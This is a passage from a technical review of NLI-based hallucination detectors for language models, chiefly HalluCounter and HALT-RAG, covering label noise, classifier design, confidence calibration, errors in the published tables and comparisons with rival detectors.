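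These results assume that the labelling mistakes do not depend on the scores. String matching probably breaks this assumption, because it fails on reworded answers and wording also affects NLI scores. The classifier can then learn to predict the mistakes. A judge's mistakes may be more common on answers that are partly right. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies a similar case, in which borderline examples are more likely to be mislabelled.

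### How wrong labels affect measured accuracy

Mistakes in the test labels matter too. Let α be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and β the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinated. If the mistakes are otherwise random,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The table applies this formula to the two agreement rates from the 500 answers, assuming that half of the labels are "hallucinated" and that both kinds of mistake are equally common.

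| True AUC | Measured with labels 89.4% right | Measured with labels 69.4% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Random labeling mistakes make a good detector look worse than it is, but systematic ones can make it look better, as experiments in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) show. Many developers label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the correct one. An answer counts as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3. If the correct answer is "Canberra", then "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.29, so this correct answer is labeled a hallucination.

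Long correct answers tend to get the wrong label in this way, so a detector that responds only to length appears to detect errors. When the researchers replaced the ROUGE-L labels with those of a language-model judge, the AUC of perplexity, a detector based on token probabilities, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on Mistral's answers to real search queries. The AUC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73, and on Llama's answers to TriviaQA it rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The researchers also compared both kinds of label with human labels on 200 answers, including many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The judge's labels had an F1 of 0.83 and the ROUGE-L labels 0.57.

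Urlana and colleagues report results with both string-matching and judge labels, and the test labels seem to change with the training labels. Two of their classifiers did about as well as guessing on Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers. The one with string-matching labels scored 0.53 in the column that is probably average precision, and the one with judge labels scored 0.34. The average precision of guessing should equal the share of answers labeled as hallucinated, so string matching apparently marked about half of these answers as hallucinated and the judge about a third. Better results with string-matching labels therefore don't show that those labels trained a better classifier.

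One classifier may also have learned to predict some of the mistakes in string-matching labels. If 30.6% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, the formula limits the measured AUC of any detector to about 0.85. The classifier, which also read the question and answer, reached 0.89 with string-matching labels on *Jeopardy!* answers from a mixture of models. The other possible explanation is that string matching was more accurate on that set than on the 500 answers.

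### The human-labelled test set

HalluCounter has 16 test sets. Fourteen have automatic labels. Seven of these use *Jeopardy!* questions and seven use Kaggle questions, with one set for each of the six models and one for a mixture of models. Three expert annotators labelled the other two sets, which contain ten answers from several models to each of 1,956 questions (956 from *Jeopardy!* and 1,000 from Kaggle), or 19,560 answers in total.

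The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.83. If half of the answers were hallucinated, two annotators would have agreed on about 92% of all answers on average. The annotators' labels are the best check on whether a classifier has learned to detect errors or only to imitate the automatic labels.

Human labels also contain mistakes. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries whose original labels had been disputed by language models. They judged whether the source supported each summary, rather than whether the summary was true. They agreed with each other on 88% of the cases from one dataset and 83% from another. Replacing the disputed labels with their decisions raised the language models' measured accuracy.

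### Decision trees and BERT

The first type of classifier works directly with the scores. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests. For example, it might flag an answer if its average contradiction score with the other answers is above 2, or if its average entailment score is below 0 and its average neutral score is above 3. The second rule could catch sets like "Modem." and "Fax machine." if the NLI model labels such pairs neutral. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones, and XGBoost is a popular implementation. Urlana and colleagues combine a decision tree, gradient boosting and XGBoost by voting.

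Decision trees suit this task because they can learn that one score matters only in combination with another. They also work with logits of any size, since a split threshold can take any value. However, each split normally tests one score, while the meaning of a logit depends on the other two from the same comparison. To learn that entailment must exceed contradiction, a tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many splits on single scores.

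The second type of classifier is BERT, which is much smaller than the models answering the questions. BERT takes text as input, so a template puts each score into a sentence after its name, such as "query-response entailment score". One version also includes the question and the answer, so it can learn patterns that the scores may not contain, for example that "Okay." is never a correct answer or that the models usually get maths problems wrong. It may also recognise some false answers from its pretraining.

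Numbers are harder for a classifier to use as text than as numeric inputs. BERT breaks a number like −3.4172 into several tokens, and nothing in its design makes 3.9 close to 4.1. It must learn the order of the numbers from examples, whereas a decision tree compares their values directly. A change in the number of decimal places could also cause BERT to make errors.

With judge labels, BERT reached an AUC of 0.85 from the six scores alone on the mixed *Jeopardy!* set. On the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* set, it reached only 0.50, both with all six scores and with every smaller selection of them. The tree ensemble reached 0.84 on the human-labelled set from the same six scores, so the scores did contain useful information. BERT's AUC of 0.50 in every case on that set suggests that it gave all the answers practically the same output. Urlana and colleagues do not explain the result, and they did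 not search for better training settings.

### From votes to a verdict

The classifier gives each answer a vote *p*ᵢ, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for accurate. The verdict on the question is "hallucinated" if

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ≥ *k*/2,

and "not hallucinated" otherwise. A tie therefore counts as hallucinated. With ten answers this happens when the votes split five to five, but with five answers a tie is impossible.

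HalluCounter also recommends one of the answers. If the verdict is "hallucinated", it looks for the lowest value of

0.3 × question–answer contradiction + 0.7 × average answer–answer contradiction.

If the verdict is "not hallucinated", the method finds the highest value of the same formula with entailment in place of contradiction. Urlana and colleagues chose the weights 0.3 and 0.7 after trying several combinations. The larger weight favours answers that agree with the others.

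The confidence score is the share of votes that match the verdict:

- (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)/*k* if the verdict is "hallucinated";
- 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)/*k* if it is "not hallucinated".

Here is an invented example with five answers, using logits for the contradiction scores.

| Answer | Vote | Question–answer contradiction | Average answer–answer contradiction | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
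| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The votes add up to 3, which is more than 2.5, so the verdict is "hallucinated" with a confidence of 3/5, or 60%. If answer A had a vote of 0, the total would be 2 and the verdict "not hallucinated", again with a confidence of 60%.

The recommended answer depends on which version of the rule a programmer follows. The paper's formula covers all the answers and selects C, but its text restricts the choice to answers whose vote matches the verdict, which leaves A, B and D and selects A. The text version would exclude two answers that the classifier labeled accurate and recommend one that it labeled false.

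People reviewed 500 recommended answers from each of the two human-labelled sets and agreed with 82.4% for *Jeopardy!* and 84% for Kaggle. These figures are not the share of recommended answers that were true, because the reviewers took HalluCounter's verdict on each answer into account and may have agreed with some false answers that it had correctly flagged.

### Why the confidence score is not a probability

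A confidence of 100% means that all the votes were the same, not that the verdict is certain to be right. A classifier that flagged every answer would always have a confidence of 100%, but its AUC would be 0.5. If each vote were a coin toss, the average confidence would still be 75% with three answers, 69% with five and 62% with ten.

The votes are also not independent. If a language model gives the same answer ten times, the classifier receives the same input ten times and produces the same vote each time. An error repeated in all ten answers therefore always has a confidence of 100%, whether or not the classifier detects it.

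Urlana and colleagues emphasise that the average confidence is above 90%. They checked 500 questions from each of four test sets by hand and listed the errors, so the confidence can be compared with the errors. The confidence figures in the table are for ten answers per question.

| Test set | Average confidence | Questions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!*, Llama-3-70B | 100% | 76.6% |
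| Kaggle, Llama-3-70B | 93% | 85.8% |
| *Jeopardy!*, human-labelled | 82% | 83.4% |
| Kaggle, human-labelled | 84% | 80.4% |

The set with the highest confidence had the most errors. In nearly all the errors on Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers, every sampled answer was wrong but HalluCounter accepted them.

The 100% confidence figure is for the best classifier on that set, a BERT model whose input also included the question and answer. It had an F1 of 0.72 and an AUC of 0.78. The tree ensemble did worse on the same answers, with an F1 of 0.54 and an AUC of 0.60. The paper does not report the ensemble's confidence separately.

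### What calibration would require

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches how often the verdicts are right, so that verdicts with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. On the two human-labelled sets, the average score is close to the accuracy, but this doesn't establish calibration, because an average of 82% could combine unanimous verdicts that are wrong too often with split verdicts that are usually right.

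To calibrate HalluCounter, a developer would need labelled questions not used in training. The developer would group the questions by confidence, measure how often the verdict was right in each group, and use that share as the new confidence. If 400 of 500 unanimous verdicts were right, a unanimous vote would get a confidence of 80%.

Calibration would not help much with Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers. Nearly every vote was unanimous, so nearly every question would get the same new confidence of about 77%, and a user still could not tell which verdicts to doubt. Calibration would first need a finer score. Both types of classifier can output a probability for each answer, but the vote records only whether it is above or below the threshold. Five answers with a probability of 0.51 therefore get the same confidence as five with 0.99. Averaging the probabilities would preserve the difference,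 so calibration could assign the two cases different confidences.

The result would also depend on the language model and the type of question. For Llama-3-70B alone, the share of questions without an error was nine points higher on Kaggle than on *Jeopardy!*, so the same conversion from votes to probabilities would not suit both.

The labels need care as well. If a judge accepts a fraction *q*₁ of the correct answers and rejects a fraction *q*₀ of the incorrect ones, and the true share of correct answers is *t*, the share that it accepts is

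*q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, which accepts 60% of answers when half are correct. Anyone who has estimated *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a sample with human labels can solve the formula for *t*, the true share of correct answers. For Qwen, Urlana and colleagues report only the overall agreement of 89.4%, which is not enough to calculate the two rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even when both rates are known, a correction may not work equally well for every model whose answers the judge labels.

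## What each score adds to detection

Urlana and colleagues trained HalluCounter's classifiers on different subsets of the six scores to see what each contributes. The table shows the tree ensemble's AUC on the human-labelled answers after training on the Qwen judge's labels.

| Scores given to the classifier | *Jeopardy!* | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Four, without the neutral scores | 0.84 | 0.69 |
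| Three answer–answer scores | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Two contradiction scores | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Three question–answer scores | 0.63 | 0.51 |

On *Jeopardy!*, nearly all of the classifier's performance comes from the answer–answer scores. Adding the question–answer scores raises the AUC by only 0.01, which means the classifier correctly ranks about one more of every hundred pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer. On Kaggle, the question–answer scores alone are no better than guessing, but adding them to the other scores raises the AUC by 0.04.

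Each figure averages the AUCs calculated separately for six *Jeopardy!* subjects or four Kaggle sources. A classifier therefore can't raise its average by recognising a maths question and flagging it because most maths answers are wrong. The 0.63 for question–answer scores must come from something more specific, such as the answer's relevance, its wording or a narrower type of question.

Adding the two entailment scores to the two contradiction scores raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.84 on *Jeopardy!* and from 0.59 to 0.69 on Kaggle. Most of this gain probably comes from entailment between answers, since the question–answer scores contribute little. However, Urlana and colleagues did not test entailment separately. Lin and colleagues also found entailment to be the better measure of similarity overall. Contradiction may be weak here because the NLI model can label conflicting short answers neutral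 when it compares them without the question.

The neutral scores add at most 0.01, even though they are raw logits and so could have contained information that the other scores lack.

### Errors in the published tables

Urlana and colleagues also report F1 and "balanced accuracy", but neither column seems to contain the usual measure. A balanced accuracy of *b* requires an AUC of at least 2*b* − 1. Every hallucinated answer above the threshold outranks every correct answer below it, so with recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* the AUC is at least *r*(1 − *f*). That is never less than *r* − *f*, which equals 2*b* − 1. For TinyLlama's Kaggle answers, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.93, which requires an AUC of at least 0.86, but the reported AUC is only 0.68. For the MathQA part of that set, it reports a balanced accuracy of 1.00, which requires a perfect AUC, and an AUC of 0.66.

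The column very probably shows average precision, although the paper does not say so. The BERT classifiers that failed on the human-labelled sets gave practically the same output for every answer, so their balanced accuracy should be 0.50. The column instead shows 0.97 for MathQA and 0.32 for general knowledge, almost regardless of which scores BERT received. This pattern fits average precision, which for an uninformative ranking equals the share of answers that are hallucinated.

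Judging by the same classifiers' scores, "F1" seems to be an average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct answers, weighted by the size of each class. If a share π of the answers is hallucinated, a detector that flags everything has a weighted F1 of 2π²/(1 + π), and one that flags nothing has 2(1 − π)²/(2 − π). For arts and humanities, where π appears to be 0.66, these formulas give 0.52 and 0.17, which both appear in the tables. The ordinary F1 for hallucinated answers would be 0.80 and 0. The formulas also fit the other nine subjects and sources to within rounding.

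Some results also seem to be in the wrong place:

- In the *Jeopardy!* summary, BERT's results with string-matching labels are identical for TinyLlama and Phi-3.5, in all 18 numbers. The paper's separate results by subject show that the Phi-3.5 row is the wrong one. They give an average AUC of 0.86 for the version that also reads the text, not 0.90.
- The tree ensemble's results by subject with string-matching labels are identical for Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Gemma's row in the *Jeopardy!* summary matches its Kaggle results to within 0.01, so neither table seems to contain its real *Jeopardy!* results.
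- The summaries of BERT's results seem to swap the question–answer and answer–answer columns. For the mixture of models on *Jeopardy!*, the summary gives 0.84 for question–answer scores and 0.66 for answer–answer scores. The results by subject give the reverse, which also agrees with the tree ensemble.
- The shares of questions that HalluCounter flagged are the same for the mixed *Jeopardy!* and Kaggle sets. Adding up the four Kaggle sources gives 72%, not the 51% in the table.

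The swapped columns matter most, because anyone who reads only the BERT summary would conclude that comparing the answer with the question was the better method. The December 2025 conference version does not correct the duplicated TinyLlama row or the "balanced accuracy" column. The misplaced rows do not affect the AUCs in this section's first table.

### Results by subject

The next table breaks down the human-labelled results by subject. The share of hallucinated answers is inferred from BERT's uninformative results, and the other columns show the tree ensemble's AUC.

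| Subject or source | Share hallucinated | Question–answer | Answer–answer | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 66% | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Geography and travel | 40% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Language | 64% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Science (*Jeopardy!*) | 52% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Social sciences | 51% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sports | 58% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| General knowledge (Kaggle) | 32% | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
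| SciQ, science | 47% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MathQA | 97% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| MathQSA | 96% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The method works about equally well on all six *Jeopardy!* subjects. Its AUC is lowest on language clues, many of which involve wordplay, but only 0.05 below its AUC on the best subjects.

On Kaggle, the question–answer scores help almost only with maths. They raise the AUC by 0.09 on MathQA and 0.06 on MathQSA, but by only 0.01 on general knowledge, and they lower it by 0.03 on SciQ. The Kaggle results therefore provide no real evidence that comparing an answer with its question helps for factual questions.

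The maths results are also uncertain because so few of the answers were correct. If each of the four sources supplied 250 of the 1,000 questions, only about 75 of the 2,500 MathQA answers would be correct. Many of those 75 would be repeated answers to the same questions, so a few questions could change the AUC noticeably. The two maths sets still make up half of the Kaggle average.

Answer–answer scores may do badly on maths because wrong answers vary even on questions the model sometimes gets right. If nearly every question produces ten different numbers, disagreement does not help find the rare correct answer. NLI models may also fail to treat two different numbers as contradictory.

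### Results by language model

On the 14 automatically labelled sets, the results depend on which model wrote the answers. The next table gives the tree ensemble's AUC with judge labels.

| Model that answered | *Jeopardy!*, question–answer | *Jeopardy!*, answer–answer | *Jeopardy!*, all six | Kaggle, question–answer | Kaggle, answer–answer | Kaggle, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
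| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mixture | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The question–answer scores add 0.07 for TinyLlama on both sets, their largest gain on Kaggle. TinyLlama is the smallest of the six models and gave the most varied answers. It may also have given more answers unrelated to the question, the errors Urlana and colleagues hoped these scores would catch.

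For Llama-3-70B on *Jeopardy!*, the question–answer scores do better than the answer–answer scores (0.61 against 0.54), the reverse of the usual order. All six scores together do no better than the question–answer scores alone. The pattern is the same for BERT once the swapped columns are corrected, with 0.67 for question–answer scores and 0.48 for answer–answer scores. The likely cause is the repeated errors that accounted for nearly all of HalluCounter's failures in the manual check of this set.

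This does not prove that the answer–answer scores become less useful as models improve. They worked much better for Llama-3-8B than for the weaker TinyLlama, and on Kaggle they worked best for Llama-3-70B. The two Llama-3 models also differ in more than size, since the paper links to a "Tool-Use" version of the 70B model, which was evidently adapted for a different purpose, and Urlana and colleagues ran it at reduced numerical precision. Still, on trivia, the method's central assumption fails only for the strongest of the six models.

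### When the classifier also reads the question and answer

With judge labels, adding the question and answer text to the six scores in BERT's input raised its AUC by 0 to 0.25 on the 14 automatically labelled sets. The gains were largest where the scores alone were least useful. The AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.78 for Llama-3-70B on *Jeopardy!* and from 0.51 to 0.68 for Mistral on Kaggle. The text added nothing for Llama-3-8B on *Jeopardy!* or Llama-3-70B on Kaggle, where the scores alone already gave AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80.

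Urlana and colleagues recommend this version as the starting point for new datasets, but on the human-labelled answers it was not clearly better than the tree ensemble, which takes no text as input. BERT had an AUC of 0.82 on *Jeopardy!* and 0.76 on Kaggle, compared with 0.84 and 0.70 for the trees.

The paper has no classifier that uses the text without the scores, so it is unclear whether the larger gains depend on NLI. BERT could have learned which questions a language model usually gets wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier can predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They used a small text model (22.7 million parameters) to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained the classifier on those numbers without Llama's answer or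 internal states.

Its AUC was between 0.67 and 0.70 on five datasets and 0.83 on a sixth, ParaRel. The 0.78 that BERT reached for Llama-3-70B is within this range, so question recognition could account for all of it. Seo and colleagues describe several ways in which a question can reveal the likely result:

- A model may know one subject much better than another. On ParaRel, Llama's accuracy in many subjects was close to either 0% or 100%.
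- A guess is right about half the time on a yes/no question, but almost never on an open one.
- Some questions have several correct answers but the dataset lists only one. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors.

Such patterns may not carry over to new questions. When Seo and colleagues put different subjects in the training and test sets, the AUC on ParaRel fell from 0.83 to 0.58 for a detector that used only the question, and from 0.89 to 0.70 for one that used Llama's internal states.

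BERT's 0.78 is an average of separate results for the six *Jeopardy!* subjects, so recognising a question's broad subject cannot explain it. But BERT could still recognise narrower types of clue, such as puns or questions about a particular decade, or detect implausible answers. Separating these possibilities would require training BERT on the question alone, on the question and answer, and on the question, answer and scores, then comparing the results.

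### Transfer to other questions

Urlana and colleagues also trained HalluCounter on one collection and tested it on the other. They probably used the BERT version that reads the text and was trained on string-matching labels, because the results on the original collections match that version's.

| Trained on | AUC on *Jeopardy!* | AUC on Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!* | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Kaggle | 0.79 | 0.76 |

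Training on Kaggle questions, most of which are maths problems, reduced the AUC on *Jeopardy!* by only 0.03. The fall would probably have been larger if the classifier had relied mainly on recognising particular kinds of question, so this is some evidence that it learned a more general relationship between the scores and errors. But the answers came from a mixture of models for which the scores work well, so the test does not show what BERT learned for Llama-3-70B, the harder case.

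The classifier trained on *Jeopardy!* oddly did better on Kaggle than the one trained on Kaggle. Its AUC is 0.80, but its figure in the "balanced accuracy" column is 0.61. If that column is average precision and the answers are the human-labelled ones, guessing should get 0.68, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.80 would not score below that. The result may come from different answers or a different calculation, so it is weak evidence of successful transfer.

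Transfer between these two collections is also a fairly easy test, because the same six language models answered both sets of questions, with the same instruction to give only the answer and the same 32-token limit. A new language model with a different style could change the NLI scores more than a new set of questions does.

### The number and length of answers

HalluCounter did equally well with three, five and ten answers. Reliance on the question–answer scores is unlikely to explain this, since the answer–answer scores were much more informative on most of the sets in the feature comparison.

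Perhaps three answers are enough when the model is weak. If a model guesses a different name almost every time, the second and third answers will usually reveal the disagreement. The averages may also reflect the form of an answer, such as one word or a full sentence, which takes few comparisons to detect. For Llama-3-70B on *Jeopardy!*, the AUC was 0.60 with three, five and ten answers, so additional samples did not make its repeated errors easier to detect.

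Urlana and colleagues tested the form of the answer more directly by adding its length and number of punctuation marks as features. Adding these to all six scores raised the tree ensemble's AUC on the human-labelled answers from 0.84 to 0.85 on *Jeopardy!* and from 0.70 to 0.74 on Kaggle. The Kaggle gain is as large as the gain from adding three question–answer scores to the answer–answer scores, and counting tokens requires no NLI model. Length could be useful on Kaggle because a model that starts working through a maths problem often reaches the 32-token limit before it gets to the answer.

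### Comparison with other detectors

Urlana and colleagues report that HalluCounter beats SelfCheckGPT by an average of 10 F1 points and InterrogateLLM by 21. InterrogateLLM uses a language model to reconstruct the question from the answer, and treats the answer as suspect if the reconstructions differ too much from the original question. The first row below is HalluCounter's result from this comparison, and the next two are for individual HalluCounter classifiers, taken from elsewhere in the paper.

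| Detector | *Jeopardy!*, F1 | *Jeopardy!*, AUC | Kaggle, F1 | Kaggle, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter, as compared | 0.743 | 0.82 | 0.782 | 0.76 |
| Tree ensemble, no neutral scores | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| BERT with text, judge labels | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.427 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
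| SAPLMA | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.773 |

The first row appears to combine the F1 of the tree ensemble with the AUC of BERT. Taken separately, neither classifier clearly beats SelfCheckGPT on both datasets. The tree ensemble beats SelfCheckGPT on *Jeopardy!*, but on Kaggle it has a higher F1 and a lower AUC. BERT is within about 0.01 of SelfCheckGPT on all four measures, probably too small a difference to matter with only about a thousand questions in each set.

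HalluCounter also has an advantage because its training questions came from the same collections as the test questions. This helps in setting a suitable threshold, which affects F1 but not AUC. SelfCheckGPT had no such training. InterrogateLLM used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.91. Its *Jeopardy!* F1 of 0.427 is about what a detector would get by giving every answer the same label, but it ranked the answers well (AUC 0.813), so much of HalluCounter's 21-point lead may be due to the threshold.

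SAPLMA is a fairer comparison for HalluCounter because both learn from labelled examples, though SAPLMA needs access to the language model's hidden states. HalluCounter had the higher AUC on *Jeopardy!*, and SAPLMA was slightly ahead on Kaggle.

Kaggle's mixture of sources complicates the comparison further. The paper does not say whether the rivals' AUCs were calculated separately for each source. If the sources were combined in equal numbers, a rule that flagged every maths answer and no others would have an AUC of about 0.83, because nearly all the maths answers are wrong. InterrogateLLM might benefit from this, since a long maths problem is hard to reconstruct from a single number. With F1 averaged over the four sources, the same rule would score about 0.70, above SelfCheckGPT and not far below HalluCounter.

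The "balanced accuracy" column does not help to rank the methods. On Kaggle, it matches every method's F1 to three decimal places, which must be a copying error. On *Jeopardy!*, HalluCounter's 0.83 is probably average precision, while some of the other methods' figures look like real balanced accuracy.

Three of the other rival methods did about as well as guessing on *Jeopardy!*. Perplexity, word overlap between samples, and EigenScore, which compares hidden states across samples, all had AUCs of about 0.50. The same methods scored between 0.59 and 0.76 in the question-answering tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests used different questions and language models, but the size of the gap suggests that Urlana and colleagues may have run these methods with unsuitable settings.

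The comparison also omits the most relevant baseline, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which averages contradiction scores and needs no training. Urlana and colleagues instead ran the prompt version, with Qwen2.5-32B checking whether one answer supports another. It is therefore unknown how much HalluCounter's extra scores and trained classifier improve on a simple formula that uses the same NLI model. That formula might do better than the two-contradiction classifier in the first table, because it leaves out the neutral class, which makes its score depend on entailment too.

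A smaller test used HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct texts. HalluCounter's accuracy was 0.70 on summaries, 0.78 on question answering and 0.93 on dialogue, compared with 0.61, 0.57 and 0.69 for SelfCheckGPT. In an earlier version of the paper, Urlana and colleagues listed two results for each task, apparently from classifiers trained on *Jeopardy!* and on Kaggle. The published table includes only the higher one. The lower results for question answering and dialogue, 0.77 and 0.90, are still well ahead of SelfCheckGPT, but the lower result for summaries, 0.60, is slightly below it.

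### Tests on newer models

The six models that wrote HalluCounter's test answers date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the models of 2026. Urlana and colleagues also ran the method on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024. They report hallucination rates of 13.5% for *Jeopardy!* and 22.6% for Kaggle, with average confidence of 90% and 83%. They do not report how often HalluCounter's verdicts on these answers were right, so the test shows only that the method can run on a model available over the internet.

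The closest evidence on newer models comes from the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, which includes the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. The table shows the AUC on question answering for this version and for a method that only measures word overlap between the samples.

| Model that answered | SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
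| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Both methods did worse on the two Qwen3 models, which are newer than the Llama models. This may be because newer models repeat more of their errors, but the families also differ in training and style, and four models are too few to establish a trend. The NLI method beat word overlap by only a small margin on three of the four models and was slightly behind on Llama-3.2-3B.

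These results do not show how HalluCounter would perform on the same answers, because Li and colleagues did not test question–answer scores or train a classifier on NLI scores. All four models are also small and open.

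## Other detectors that use NLI scores, and their rivals

HalluCounter checks answers without a source text, but many applications have one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The documents can serve as the premise, and "hallucination" then means a claim they do not support. HALT-RAG and the SciHal systems work this way, so their results are not directly comparable with HalluCounter's.

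### HALT-RAG: two frozen NLI models and a small classifier

Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, leave the weights of their NLI models unchanged and train only a simple classifier on the outputs. The system works as follows:

1. It cuts the source and the generated text into windows of 320 tokens and pairs them up.
2. Two NLI models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, score every pair.
3. It takes the maximum and the mean of the NLI probabilities across the pairs.
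4. It adds the lengths of the two texts, their ratio and two measures of word overlap.
5. A linear classifier combines all these features into one score, and a calibration step converts the score into a probability.

Taking the maximum matters because the evidence for a claim often appears in only one place. If one window entails an answer with probability 0.9 and three others with 0.1, the mean is only 0.3. But the windows do not overlap, so if the evidence is split between two of them, each may fail to entail the answer.

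Goswami and Kurra name the general DeBERTa-v3-large model, which has no trained NLI layer. They presumably used a version trained for NLI, because an untrained layer would produce arbitrary scores.

The classifier and the calibration step both learn from labelled examples. A classifier does better on examples it has trained on, so calibrating it on its scores for those examples would make it look too reliable. Goswami and Kurra avoid this with out-of-fold training. They split the data into five parts, train the classifier on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Each example then has a score from a classifier that never trained on it, and the calibration step learns from these scores.

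They report calibration errors of 0.005 to 0.013, meaning that the stated probabilities differ from the actual rates by about one percentage point on average. However, as the paper describes it, they fitted the calibration step on the same out-of-fold scores they used to measure this error. For summaries and dialogue they used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of hallucinations among examples with similar scores. This makes the error small almost automatically on the examples used for fitting.

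The table shows the results on HaluEval. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which also imply that half of the examples are hallucinated.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.7122 | 0.8514 | 0.7756 | 34% |
| Question answering | 0.9838 | 0.9735 | 0.9786 | 2% |
| Dialogue | 0.7059 | 0.7756 | 0.7391 | 32% |

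Flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.67, so the results for summaries and dialogue are modest. The system can leave the least certain tenth of the examples unclassified, which raises precision to 0.798 on summaries and 0.783 on dialogue. But the published F1 scores imply recall falls to about 0.77 and 0.67, so part of the gain comes from flagging fewer examples.

Goswami and Kurra removed features one group at a time on a development set of summaries. F1 fell from 0.768 to 0.723 without entailment and to 0.747 without contradiction. They suggest the reason may be that HaluEval's false summaries more often add unsupported details than contradict the source. Entailment was also the more useful score in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

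### Could answer length explain the question-answering result?

In HaluEval's question-answering set, the correct answers are mostly short phrases, while the hallucinated ones, which ChatGPT wrote, are often whole sentences. For a question about which of two magazines started first, the correct answer is "Arthur's Magazine" and the hallucinated one is "First for Women was started first." A detector could get this pair right by flagging the longer answer.

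HALT-RAG's features include answer length, and its linear classifier can easily learn a length threshold. Goswami and Kurra chose a different type of linear classifier for this task because the two classes were easier to separate with a straight boundary. We would expect this if a single feature, such as length, accounted for most of the difference between the classes.

Results from other systems also suggest that NLI alone would not reach 98% accuracy. The MNLI-trained model that Chen and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 misjudged about a fifth of the answers, even though they first turned each one into a full statement. HalluCounter had an accuracy of 78%. It was trained on other questions, so it could not learn HaluEval's length pattern, but it also had no source text.

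This does not prove that length explains the result. Goswami and Kurra did not test a classifier that used length alone, and they removed the length and overlap features only for summaries, where F1 fell by 1.3 points. A simple way to check is to rewrite the correct answers as full sentences. If the false alarm rate then rose sharply from 2%, the classifier would have been relying on the form of the answers.

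### Fine-tuning the NLI model instead

A developer with labelled examples can also use them to train the NLI model itself. SciHal 2025, a competition on detecting hallucinations in scientific answers, provides a comparison. Teams received claims from an AI research assistant's answers and the abstracts the assistant had cited, and labelled each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. The organisers had used a language model to falsify about three quarters of the claims.

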